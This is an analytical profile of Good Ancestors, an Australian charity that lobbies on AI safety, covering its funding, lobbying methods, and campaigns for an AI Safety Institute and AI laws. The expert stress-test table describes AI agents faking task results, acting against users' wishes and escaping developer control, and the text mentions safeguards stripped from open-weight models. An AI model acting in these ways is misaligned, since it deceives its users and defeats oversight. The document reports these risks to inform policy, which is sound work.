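# Good Ancestors Policy: Australian advocacy on AI safety and catastrophic risk

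## What Good Ancestors is and how it works

Good Ancestors is a small Australian charity that lobbies governments to reduce catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of events that kill or harm people on a national or global scale. Examples include an engineered pandemic and humans losing control of a powerful AI system. The charity began work in 2022 as Good Ancestors Project, later became Good Ancestors Policy, and is now called Good Ancestors. Its chief executive is Greg Sadler, a former public servant. About 80% of its effort goes to AI and the rest to pandemics and other disasters, according to a 2025 funding appeal by the charity. It writes proposals and open letters, gives evidence to parliamentary committees, and holds many meetings.

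### Origins, legal form and people

Good Ancestors seems to be the successor to an earlier organisation, the Institute for Effective Policy. In 2021 Scott Alexander, who writes the American blog Astral Codex Ten, gave money through his small-grants programme, ACX Grants, to Nathan Ashby, an Australian lobbyist who often commented on the blog. By 2022 Ashby, Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings had founded the institute, as Alexander reported in the blog's *ACX Grants Project Updates*. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he later described Good Ancestors as the same organisation "after a change in name and leadership". That is probably too simple, because the Parliament of Australia lists the institute and the "Good Ancestors Project" as separate authors of submissions to a single Senate inquiry, so the two existed side by side for a while.

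The charity is legally a company, Good Ancestors Policy Ltd, with an address in Parkdale, Melbourne. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd* (2026), which uses data from the official charity register, reports that in 2023 the charity had revenue of A$695,000, spending of A$146,000, one full-time employee and six volunteers. Only A$27,000 of the revenue came from donations. The surplus looks like grant money for several years that arrived at once.

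A second company makes it easy to get these figures wrong. The Good Ancestors Project Ltd also has a Parkdale address and shares two directors with the charity, but it has its own business number, the website of a body called the Wollemi Foundation, and "other charities" as its beneficiaries. It took in A$1.3 million in 2023 and spent slightly more than it received, according to CivicGraph's *The Good Ancestors Project Ltd* (2026). None of that is the lobbying charity's income. (The confusion is partly home-made, since the charity published its early work under that very name, for instance Good Ancestors Project's *Disaster ready fund*, an account of its submission to a 2022 Senate inquiry.)

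Sadler spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where he worked on the COVID-19 response, cyber and critical infrastructure security, and counter-terrorism, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. He has also been a senior political adviser. He sits on the boards or advisory boards of four other charities. Global Shield and ALLFED also work on global catastrophes; the others are Ashgro and Effective Altruism Australia. Recent grants let him hire Luke Freeman and Emily Grundy. Freeman used to run Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and Grundy had researched AI governance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their signatures on an open letter show that by May 2026 Freeman was chief operating officer and Grundy was policy officer. The letter is in DISR (2026), a file of emails that the federal Department of Industry, Science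 and Resources (DISR) released in August 2026 under freedom-of-information law.

### Effective altruism and the money

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them have concluded that preventing global catastrophes is one of the best ways to do this. Good Ancestors comes out of this movement and has said so. Sadler (2023) gave a talk, *Good Ancestors*, at an effective altruism conference, and its description presents his work as turning the movement's ideas and research into state and federal policy. He was then secretary of Effective Altruism Australia. Nathan Sherburn, whom the charity named as part of its team in 2025, signed the 2026 letter as chief technology officer of Effective Altruism Australia.

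Much of the charity's money comes from funders close to the same movement. The largest sum on record came from one of them, the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants worth about US$580,000 over two years under its programme on advanced AI (Open Philanthropy, *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*). It gave a further A$46,140 to Chelsea Liang to work on biosecurity policy as an employee of the charity (Open Philanthropy, *Chelsea Liang Biosecurity Policy in Australia*). ACX Grants paid $65,000 in February 2024 (Scene Wiki, *Good Ancestors*) and the same amount in 2025 (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025). The exception is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, which funded the charity's research on novel AI risks.

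The charity does not want any one donor to supply more than half its funds. Each dollar from someone else therefore allows it to accept another dollar from its biggest funder, and its 2025 appeal used this as a selling point. Raising money in Australia is harder because donors there cannot claim a tax deduction for gifts to charities that tackle existential risks, according to the charity's *Donation FAQs*. It lobbies to change that rule, and would benefit if the government did so.

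Alexander argues that Americans have reason to fund lobbying in Canberra because countries of Australia's size help set international standards, companies will usually obey a tolerable rule in any sizeable market, and AI safety is so short of money that a single national institute would noticeably enlarge the field. He also sees Australia as a base for influence in the small Pacific island states, each of which has a full vote at the United Nations. A donor who gave US$5,000 in 2023 through Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, also cited the precedent of plain tobacco packaging, which Australia introduced first and more than 20 countries have since copied.

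But the same donor thought advocacy in Australia seemed more speculative than direct research, and in 2023 considered the charity reasonably likely to close whether or not it got the money. The tobacco precedent is also a weaker guide for AI, because cigarettes are sold in every country and any government can copy the packet rule at home, whereas the companies that build the most capable AI models are mostly in the United States and China. An Australian rule would have to influence those companies through their access to the Australian market or by setting an example.

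### From "existential risk" to "intergenerational fairness"

*Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), Good Ancestors Policy's October submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, opens by describing the charity as "dedicated to reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity". An existential risk is one that threatens to end humanity or permanently damage its prospects. The charity also spoke of reducing existential risk in a submission to the federal Department of Home Affairs. By 2025 its funding appeal used the phrase "global catastrophic risks". In May 2026 it introduced itself to the Attorney-General's office as "an Australian not for profit focused on intergenerational fairness".

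The emails in the DISR file suggest that the label depends on the reader at least as much as on the year, so the change may not mean the charity has moved away from its founding concern. The May 2026 email went to a copyright adviser and was about a permit scheme for training AI on creative works, where mentioning human extinction would not have helped. Three months earlier, in an email about AI safety, the charity said plainly that some researchers and company leaders take loss of control seriously and think it could end in extinction.

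### Submissions, and what a charity may say

Much of the charity's public work is writing submissions to government inquiries and consultations. When an Australian parliamentary committee opens an inquiry, or a department opens a consultation, it publishes its questions and a closing date, and anyone may respond. Committees number the submissions and normally publish them. The charity's submission to a New South Wales inquiry is No 18, and a Senate list of submissions includes the Good Ancestors Project, the Insurance Council of Australia and private citizens. The committee may then call some submitters to give evidence in person before it publishes a final report, whose recommendations do not bind the government.

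A submission on its own is weak evidence of influence, because it takes only the effort of writing one. Invitations to speak are scarcer. Good Ancestors gave oral evidence to a Senate inquiry on AI alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and says it was the only nonprofit to do so.

Australia has had a national charities regulator and a statutory definition of "charity" since 2013, according to Justice Connect's *Registration as a charity with the ACNC* (2025). Under the Charities Act 2013, a charity may campaign for or against a change in law or policy if the campaign serves its charitable purpose. It may not have the purpose of promoting or opposing a political party or candidate, so it cannot tell people how to vote. It may still compare and rank the parties' policies, for example by helping to publish an election scorecard on AI safety.

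### The method

Good Ancestors described how it works in the 2025 appeal. It first looks for an issue with large stakes where it has something to add and there is a "policy window", a period when conditions make change possible. A typical window is when a government is drafting a national plan. The charity then does three things, roughly in order.

Good Ancestors starts by adapting research and proposals from elsewhere to Australia. For example, Europol, the European Union's police agency, had published a report on deepfakes that urged police forces to use foresight and scenario exercises. In its New South Wales submission, the charity adapted this into a request that the state build up forecasting inside its own police agencies, and that those agencies hand over to regulators any risk too large for policing to contain. The submission also made much stronger requests, including that the state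 consider making it a crime to create or use AI systems with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards if AI developers failed to regulate themselves. The charity conceded that its proposals might at first sound "heavy-handed". More recently it has also done original research, which it says is partly to gain credibility.

Good Ancestors also puts pressure on government from outside, which it calls the "outside game". Sadler appears on television and radio and writes for a national security publication, and the charity recruits allies with no history of working on AI, including church groups, unions, animal advocates and youth advocates. Biosecurity academics, the independent MP Kate Chaney and the social justice advocate of the Uniting Church in Victoria and Tasmania signed its May 2026 open letter on synthetic DNA. Copies went to the prime minister and the opposition.

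The "inside game" is direct contact with ministers, members of parliament and their advisers. In Australia each minister has a private office of political staff, separate from the department's permanent public servants, and these advisers have a large say in what the minister reads and whom the minister meets. The charity reported about ten times as many meetings with elected politicians as a year earlier, but gave no starting number, so it is hard to tell how many meetings that is. It also reported "echoes", where officials said they had heard similar ideas from other people. The charity takes this as a sign that the outside game works, and it may well be. But, as with most lobbying, an official who hears the same proposal from a church, a union and a think tank may mistake one coordinated campaign for three independent opinions.

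In an appeal written to raise money, the charity listed results as proof that its method succeeds. It said the government had used its briefs in internal decisions and had changed the rules of a fund so that grants could go to work on global catastrophic risks. It also said government reviews had adopted specific recommendations, including one to extend tax-deductible giving to animal welfare and catastrophic risk reduction. Government, think tanks and industry groups had cited its work, and it had briefed Australian delegates to international meetings and organised public health leaders to call for pandemic prevention. Readers can check the fund, the reviews and the citations against published documents. The use of its briefs inside government is harder to check, and the charity said it could not make all its evidence public.

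### A breakfast in Parliament House

The DISR file shows Good Ancestors' direct work with government in more detail than a funding appeal can. It contains correspondence from July 2025 to June 2026, much of it between Good Ancestors and the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. The department blacked out most of the names, so a reader can attribute the emails to the charity but not to a particular person there.

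Good Ancestors and the government first met on 23 July 2025, while the government was preparing its National AI Plan. The charity wrote that afternoon to answer a challenge from the minister, and again the next day about a new American AI policy. In August it sent the report of its "legislation stress test", an expert exercise on gaps in Australian law, and later sent a reminder when a departmental official did not reply about it. By 3 October it had discussed the report with the department, and it followed up with an invitation.

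Good Ancestors arranged for CivAI, a US group that demonstrates how AI tools can be misused, to show members of parliament some scenarios over breakfast in a Canberra committee room, from 7:30 to 8:30 am on 5 November. In one scenario, AI helped someone make a biological weapon. A private session was available if the minister could not attend, but he came to the breakfast.

On 17 November Good Ancestors wrote to the minister's office again. It noted that he had said he was keen to work further with it and with Global Shield while the plan was being drafted, and asked what should happen next. Days earlier, the AI company Anthropic had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. Good Ancestors pointed out that this closely resembled what CivAI had shown, and asked for the plan to include an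 AI Safety Institute and a system for reporting AI incidents.

The adviser replied the next day and offered a meeting that week. They met at Parliament House on the afternoon of 20 November. At 5:01 pm that day, the charity emailed its proposal for the institute, a brief on synthetic DNA, and a sentence on DNA screening that the government could put straight into the plan. An hour later, the adviser replied that the office had already followed up with the department about synthetic DNA, and called the charity's input "very helpful".

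We know of the minister's enthusiasm only from the charity's email, and advisers are polite to most people. The speed of what followed is stronger evidence that the breakfast helped. Within fifteen days, the charity had a meeting, had put its proposals to the office drafting the policy, and had prompted at least one query to the department. The breakfast was probably not the sole cause, since the office had known the charity for four months and had a plan to finish. But it gave the charity a reason to write and something vivid to mention.

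Good Ancestors followed the same pattern in February 2026, when scientists from many countries published the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The charity told its government contact that it was one of a handful of civil society organisations worldwide to have contributed, and that it was offering every federal MP and senator a briefing. The report makes no policy recommendations. "Good Ancestors can fill this gap", the charity wrote, and its first suggestion was mandatory safety screening of imported synthetic DNA. On 2 March it suggested meeting for coffee, and the contact replied that evening with a date.

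## The campaign for an Australian AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026

On 25 November 2025 the Australian Government announced an AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the industry department. Good Ancestors had sought a body like it for about two years, through its own submissions and through Australians for AI Safety, a public campaign that the charity coordinates and Sadler speaks for.

### From a letter to a Senate hearing

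In June 2023 the government asked the public how Australia should govern AI. According to the Australians for AI Safety press release *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, the industry minister, Ed Husic, had dismissed talk of catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". A group of Australian AI specialists responded to him with an open letter asking Australia to make sure that global agreements took account of longer-term risks and to give more support to AI safety research in universities. The letter did not yet ask for an institute, but the campaign said that Singapore and the European Union had technical bodies for testing AI and that Australia had not proposed one.

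By October, Good Ancestors Policy had turned the remark into a recommendation. In its New South Wales submission, it urged the state to join other governments in setting up a national AI safety laboratory to test and continually monitor the AI systems the state used. It also wanted the state to keep out new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) until their developers could show, through research into the models' inner workings, that unpredictable behaviour was highly unlikely. No developer of a large language model could have met that test in 2023. The charity was also exasperated with the federal government, and recounted a public meeting at which one of its key advisers compared worrying about such risks to the Wright brothers planning rules for a Mars colony.

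The Senate opened an inquiry into the adoption of AI in March 2024. In its submission, summarised in its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024), Good Ancestors proposed that an institute evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research on the safety of frontier models, and work with similar bodies abroad. It also asked for safety screening of synthetic DNA. More than 40 Australian AI experts made a joint submission through the campaign, and their main request was also for an institute.

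Sadler gave evidence on 16 August. Australia already had a National AI Centre to promote adoption, but Sadler told the senators that this goal competed with safety. A separate institute like Britain's could focus on the next generation of models. The campaign reported in Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024) that Microsoft's regional policy lead also supported an institute at the hearing. David Pocock, an independent senator, replied "That seems very doable to me" when he heard what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes.

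The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence did not take up the idea in its report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), whose first recommendation was a new law on high-risk uses of AI. But Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, called for a national AI safety centre in the next budget and quoted Sadler's evidence in support.

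### The economic case

In January 2025 the charity asked the Treasury for A$8–50 million a year for the institute. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) argued that the institute would more than pay for itself, partly by supporting exports of AI assurance (testing and certifying that AI systems are safe). It cited a forecast that the world market for assurance would reach $276 billion by 2030, and Australia's good record in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity. It also argued that Australians were more worried about AI than people elsewhere, that the resulting slow adoption was expensive, and that an institute would reassure them.

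The charity put the institute's cost at 0.001–0.1% of the yearly benefits from faster adoption. That comparison is much too generous. One gets these percentages only by dividing the institute's budget by the entire forecast value of AI to Australia in 2030, between A$45 billion and A$600 billion. Most of that value would presumably arrive even without an institute. The relevant number is how much extra adoption an institute would cause, which the charity did not estimate.

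### An election and two demands

The campaign's open letter of March 2025 called on whoever won the coming federal election to create an AI Safety Institute and pass an AI Act. Sadler thought the institute would be easier to get. In Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, he conceded that an AI Act might have a "rocky political path", because American technology companies were already complaining to the Trump administration about Australian regulation. An institute carried no such risk, and it would also make Australia less dependent on other countries for technical expertise, which they might otherwise use as a bargaining chip.

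The campaign put both demands to parties and candidates and published the answers as a scorecard. The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and Trumpet of Patriots backed both in full, as did Pocock and some other independents, according to Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". Labor and the Coalition, the only two groups with a realistic chance of governing, each got a question mark. The Coalition replied at some length about Labor's inaction but took no position.

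Labor won. On 14 May, Tim Ayres's first day as industry minister, the campaign sent him the letter, with signatures from hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens. The charity had a longer list ready in Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, which made six requests:

- launch the institute;
- recruit leading Australian experts working overseas to the government's expert panel;
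- pass an AI Act;
- add specific guidance on advanced AI to the voluntary AI Safety Standard;
- bid to host an international AI safety summit;
- invest in computing infrastructure that uses Australia's clean energy.

For later years it floated a global treaty that would cap how capable AI systems may become.

Throughout the election campaign, Sadler and his allies cited a promise Australia had made by signing the Seoul Declaration at an AI summit in May 2024. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) described Australia as the only signatory that had not set up an institute. The trade publication InnovationAus later repeated this as fact in *Australia to Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025). The claim is doubtful because Germany and Italy also signed, and neither seems to have had a national institute at the time. Neither is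 in the campaign's lists of countries that did. The claim is true only if the European Union's AI Office counts as an institute for its member countries.

The promise was also looser than the campaign made it sound. The signatories supported one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions, so a government could have pointed to a research programme instead of an institute. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute describes the declaration only as a commitment to advance the science of AI safety. But the government accepted the campaign's reading, which made the exact wording much less important. At the press conference in Ayres's *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025), Charlton said that Australia had committed at Seoul to establish an institute and was now delivering.

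### What the polls measured

Good Ancestors has surveyed experts, but other organisations ran the public polls it cites. The table traces the main figures.

| Figure | Who ran the survey, and when | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| 80% call AI risk a global priority | University of Queensland, early 2024, just over 1,100 adults | Agreement that preventing catastrophic AI risk should rank with pandemics and nuclear war |
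| 86% want a new regulator | Apparently the same survey | Support for a new government body to regulate AI |
| 69% are concerned about AI | Apparently Ipsos, 2023, in many countries | Whether AI makes people nervous |
| 36% are willing to trust AI | University of Melbourne and KPMG, published April 2025, in many countries | Willingness to trust AI systems |
| 90% would trust AI more with an institute | University of Queensland, published November 2025 | Expected effect of an institute that works to understand AI risks |

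The campaign was careless with a few numbers. In March 2025 it reported that eight in ten Australians wanted their country to lead on international AI governance, but the May white paper put the share at 94%, with no reference. The white paper also gives 78% as the share of Australians "concerned about negative outcomes", while Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) gives it as the share who demand stronger regulation. A mix-up seems more likely than two questions producing the same percentage. The Queensland researchers are also not neutral. Michael Noetel, who led the November 2025 survey, commented on the institute in the campaign's press release. This is a reason to look for other polls, though it does not make the results wrong.

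In August 2025, the polling firm Talbot Mills surveyed 2,004 adults for the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body with its own campaign for safe AI. In Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025), 46% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, 35% thought the opposite, and 64% felt AI was moving too fast. 59% agreed that it was an existential threat to humankind. Yet when asked to name the key issue facing Australia in one word, only one of the 2,004 answered AI. People will agree that AI is dangerous when someone raises it, then go back to worrying about the cost of living. Hardly anyone votes on AI, which may be why both major parties felt free to leave the scorecard blank.

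Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) argue that distrust, not over-regulation, holds back AI adoption. This is plausible for some people. In the Talbot Mills poll, 79% of those who did not use AI tools thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 54% of those who did. But this could just as well mean that using AI makes people more comfortable with it. Australians have also adopted AI quickly despite distrusting it. In its response to the Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) put adoption among small and medium businesses at 40% and ranked Australia highly for consumer use.

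The white paper stretched the argument further by promising a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". This appears to be a Tech Council of Australia figure from the pre-budget submission, where fast adoption is worth 156% more a year than slow adoption by 2030, or about 2.6 times as much. The charity attributed the whole gap between fast and slow adoption to trust.

Even if trust does drive adoption, an institute can reassure the public only if people know about it. In February 2026, only 9% of Australians had heard of either the institute or the National AI Plan, published two months earlier, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026). In the same poll, 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones when given only those two options. The argument about trust still persuaded its intended audience. In a speech to an AI safety forum, Charlton called a shortage of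 trust the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI.

### The announcement

Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that a member of Charlton's staff asked Good Ancestors for a chat on the morning of 24 November 2025. Within three hours, the charity had sent a supportive quotation, which called a "world-leading AI Safety Institute" one of the best ways to keep Australians safe. The office replied, "Fantastic, thanks heaps!" *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), published the next day, quoted only Ayres and Charlton. Sadler used almost the same words as the charity's quotation in the campaign's own press release. The office may have wanted something to show journalists, or just to know that the most vocal advocates would support the announcement.

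Charlton's office had received the charity's proposal for an institute only four days before. The charity had written it about a year earlier with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and admitted in the covering email that part of it was out of date because institutes abroad had since begun to fill a gap in work on AI agents. Officials supplied a draft media release and talking points on 20 and 21 November, and by 24 November they described planning for the institute's structure, computing and recruitment as well advanced (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2026). The proposal is very unlikely to have decided the matter at that stage. If it made a difference, it did so earlier, but no document released so far shows when.

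Others also claimed credit for the institute. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler thanked hundreds of people who had signed letters and contacted politicians, and said the institute would not have happened without them. ATSE (2025), the national academy of technology and engineering, was pleased that the government had taken up the recommendation it had published the week before. The Business Council of Australia had also called for an institute. Given this many supporters and a pledge made at an international summit, it is hard to say that any one group was necessary.

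To help with recruitment, Good Ancestors then asked AI safety specialists, including people at leading AI companies and foreign institutes, what would attract them to the new body and what would put them off. It sent first results to Charlton's office on 9 December. Of the 139 final respondents, 67.9% said strong international connections would attract them or people like them, as Cyber Daily reported in *Survey* (2026). Ninety per cent called an overly bureaucratic culture a deal breaker, and more than half said the same of a budget below A$10 million a year. While 58.2% wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 30.6% wanted it to focus on catastrophic risks. The charity found respondents through its own contacts, so they do not represent the whole field, but they are roughly the people the institute would need to hire.

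### A small branch of a large department

The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year. The four-year funding averages about A$7.5 million a year, a little below the range Good Ancestors had requested and below the level that more than half the specialists had called a deal breaker. The first year's share was only A$3.5 million, according to *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report on a Senate hearing where Pocock pressed Ayres about the money. Britain's institute gets about A$120 million a year. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) argued for up to A$100 million a year. She linked Britain's larger budget to its early access to major models for safety testing, including Anthropic's Mythos.

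Britain is the outlier, though. Canada has allocated about A$50 million over five years and Singapore spends around A$11 million a year, according to the research centre ADM+S. Australia spends less than either, but about as much per head as Canada. Ayres told the Senate hearing that the institute would get "stronger and better over time". The critics' best point is that a small country pays no less than a large one for the computing power and staff needed to test frontier models, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

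The institute's first general manager is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. ABC News (2026) revealed her appointment, citing two unnamed sources, and Pocock asked why the government had not announced it. In November, Noetel had asked for a leader who focused on frontier AI safety and had credibility in Silicon Valley. Conroy is known for responsible AI, a broader field. The institute has four teams, which track emerging risks, test models, advise agencies and deal with regulators. Its staff are ordinary public servants, and a recruitment post, *Join the Founding Team*, invited applications from Australian citizens.

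Officials planned to have in-house testing of frontier models running by 30 April 2026. The institute now reports that it has technical specialists on staff, sponsors a gathering of researchers called the AI Safety Forum, and works with AI companies under memorandums of understanding. It also lists joint tests with other countries, including tests of whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud. But it credits these tests to "Australia" without saying which it carried out itself, and the department was already doing some international safety work before the institute existed.

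The institute's remit is less clear than its budget. On the day of the announcement, Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would have the capability to "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Three months later, officials told Charlton that it was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. The two statements are compatible if the institute finds problems and existing regulators deal with them, but a reader of the first would have expected a body with stronger powers.

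The institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, not the independent body that the campaign had described in its election scorecard. It does not advise the public directly. Its findings reach businesses and the public mainly through the National AI Centre. Sadler had told the Senate that the Centre's duty to promote AI was the reason for a separate institute.

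## Proposals for AI law and AI training in Australia, 2024 to 2026

While campaigning for an institute, Good Ancestors pressed for laws to bind the companies that build AI models. It has argued since 2024, with little change, that the law should put the burden on the developer because an Australian business that uses a model can do little about a flaw inside it. Unlike its other proposals, one from 2026 would ease a restriction on these companies by letting them train models in Australia without permission from copyright owners.

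### Consumer law and cyber security

In October 2024 the Treasury asked whether the Australian Consumer Law, which covers faulty goods and misleading sellers, was adequate for AI. The law applies the same tests to AI as to other products. In its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, Good Ancestors doubted that this neutrality would protect people in practice, because businesses feel pressure to adopt AI even when they cannot assess its risks. The charity wanted developers to bear the cost of the harm their systems cause. It also urged the Treasury to judge the law against the AI systems of the coming years, since an AI accident could do far more damage than a faulty consumer product.

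A year later the Treasury concluded that the consumer law was broadly adequate. In an email to Charlton's office the same day, which is in the DISR file, Good Ancestors complained that the review's worked example of AI risk was a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture. The criticism is fair, but the Treasury and the charity were partly answering different questions. Consumer law mostly protects people who buy things. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus may have bought nothing, so the law could work well for shoppers without addressing the charity's main concern.

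That October, the charity made a second submission, *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, to a parliamentary committee examining a package of cyber security bills. Good Ancestors warned that within the next term of government, unskilled attackers might run thousands of AI bots that found and exploited weaknesses on their own. It asked Parliament to count AI models and the computers that run them as critical assets, and to name "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires in the official explanation of the bills. It was still asking for the change to critical assets in December 2025.

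### An AI Act modelled on aviation

The federal government was then planning broader rules. Barrett recounts in *Australia's AI policy vacuum* that Husic proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024 for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as healthcare, employment and policing. His successor, Ayres, preferred lighter regulation.

On 23 July 2025 Good Ancestors sent Charlton's office a proposed AI law that it hoped would suit a reluctant government. Parliament would pass a short AI Act requiring developers to meet best-practice safety standards and deployers (businesses that put AI to use) to meet separate standards. The standards would be set in delegated legislation, meaning rules that a minister or regulator makes under powers granted by Parliament, so the minister could adopt new international standards without returning to Parliament each time. Australia already regulates aviation through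 standards linked to international treaties, and the charity hoped for an AI equivalent of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind the world's common aviation rules. Adopting international standards would also make it harder to accuse Australia of overreach.

A month later, Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on the national cyber security strategy, added detail to the Act. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, which explains how they manage serious risks, and a scorecard for each model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would need stronger safeguards than others because developers cannot recall them. The charity cited research in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests as released, and with about 95% after researchers removed their safeguards.

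The aviation comparison is weak on standards. Aviation has detailed standards to adopt, but in April 2026 the charity told the government that no standardised set of evaluations or performance thresholds existed for AI models. An Act like this could therefore have enforced little beyond disclosure at first. Disclosure would still have been useful, since nobody can write good standards for products without seeing the makers' test results.

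### The legislation stress test

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended using existing laws wherever possible and regulating specific technologies only "as a last resort" (quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2025). It also wanted the guardrails paused until the government had completed a "gap analysis" of existing law. Good Ancestors published its own gap analysis, which it called a stress test, on 19 August.

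The charity asked 64 experts about five threats, using a method from Britain's national risk assessment. They judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely each threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be. The scale ran as follows:

- moderate: at least 9 deaths or A$20 million in economic cost;
- significant: at least 41 deaths or A$200 million;
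- severe: at least 201 deaths or A$2 billion;
- catastrophic: more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

| Threat | Measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely (55% chance or more) | Harm could be significant or worse | Harm could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents: an AI agent bungles its task or fakes the result | 78% | 71% | 48% | – |
| Unauthorised agent actions: an agent competently does something its user never wanted | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
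| Open-weight misuse: someone strips the safeguards from a downloadable model | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Dangerous capabilities: a model helps people make weapons or mount cyberattacks | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control: a model escapes its developer's control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The experts considered access to dangerous capabilities the top priority. The charity concluded that existing regulators could handle AI in medical devices or aircraft, but that no regulator was responsible for the underlying general-purpose models.

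The experts came from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Neither that press release nor the cyber security submission explains how the charity chose them. Two of the three outside contributors quoted in the release, Alexander Saeri and Jamie Freestone, later signed the charity's open letter on synthetic DNA. This is consistent with a panel drawn from the charity's own network, but it is weak evidence about the other 62 people. With so few respondents, the difference between 78% and 80% is about one person.

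A panel like this can show that informed people from several fields see the same gap in the law, but only a review of the statutes can establish that the gap exists. The experts were not alarmed about every risk, since fewer than one in five thought serious harm from loss of control was likely. The most useful claim in the cyber security submission, which a lawyer could check, is that no Australian regulation required developers to assess models for dangerous information or prohibited the release of models that posed such risks.

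The survey is also a poor source of forecasts. An expert who thought small incidents likely and a disaster possible would score a threat high on both likelihood and severity, without thinking a disaster likely. The charity's publicity obscured this distinction. In The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the charity put the chance of the dangerous-capabilities threat at 40–50% and then said that, if it happened, it would cause 201 to 1,000 deaths a year. The 40–50% was the chance of passing a much lower threshold of nine deaths or A$20 million. The same article ranks loss of control with pandemics in likelihood and consequence, but this comparison can only be rough because it sets one survey against the British government's risk assessment.

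The government did not follow the panel. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory rules the government had once proposed for high-risk AI, as Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* noted. The plan still allowed for "targeted laws where needed", in the words of DISR's *Keep Australians safe*.

### Data centres and the SOCI Act

Three weeks after the plan appeared, Good Ancestors turned to an existing law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act). The Act makes operators of essential assets plan for hazards, report cyber incidents and disclose who owns the assets. It also lets the government direct operators to act in a crisis. The Act covers a data centre only if it handles "business-critical data" and "wholly or primarily" serves governments or other critical infrastructure.

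Good Ancestors argued in *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure* that both conditions could exclude AI. A data centre that runs a general-purpose model serves everybody, so its main customers may never be critical ones. It may also hold only model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and these may not count as business-critical data.

To illustrate the problem, the submission describes an imaginary data centre in Tasmania that runs a model called GPT6. Millions of people use the model directly, while hospitals and banks rely on it through other software. In midsummer, saboteurs disable the cooling and power. The servers overheat, the model goes offline within hours, and diagnostic tools and fraud detection fail across the country. The government can give orders to the hospitals and banks, but not to the data centre, whose operator never had to plan properly for sabotage.

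Good Ancestors thought the Act would probably not cover the A$7 billion campus that OpenAI and the data-centre company NEXTDC had just announced for Sydney. That is less certain than the Tasmanian case, because NEXTDC also promised to serve government, finance and defence customers, and coverage would depend largely on how much of the campus they used.

The charity wanted the Act to cover data centres that train or run widely used models, whoever their customers are, and eventually the models themselves. There are precedents in Britain, which uses capacity thresholds, and in Singapore, where the law takes into account how many organisations an outage would disrupt.

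The case is much stronger for centres that run models than for centres that train them. If a training centre loses power, development stops, but copies of finished models keep working elsewhere. The better reason to protect a training centre is that someone might steal the weights or tamper with the model. The submission's second scenario, in which a foreign attacker rents computing power in Sydney, supports the charity's argument less than intended. It implies that the Act's ownership register would have identified the customer, but the register covers who owns and controls an asset, and renting some processors would not normally make a customer an owner or controller.

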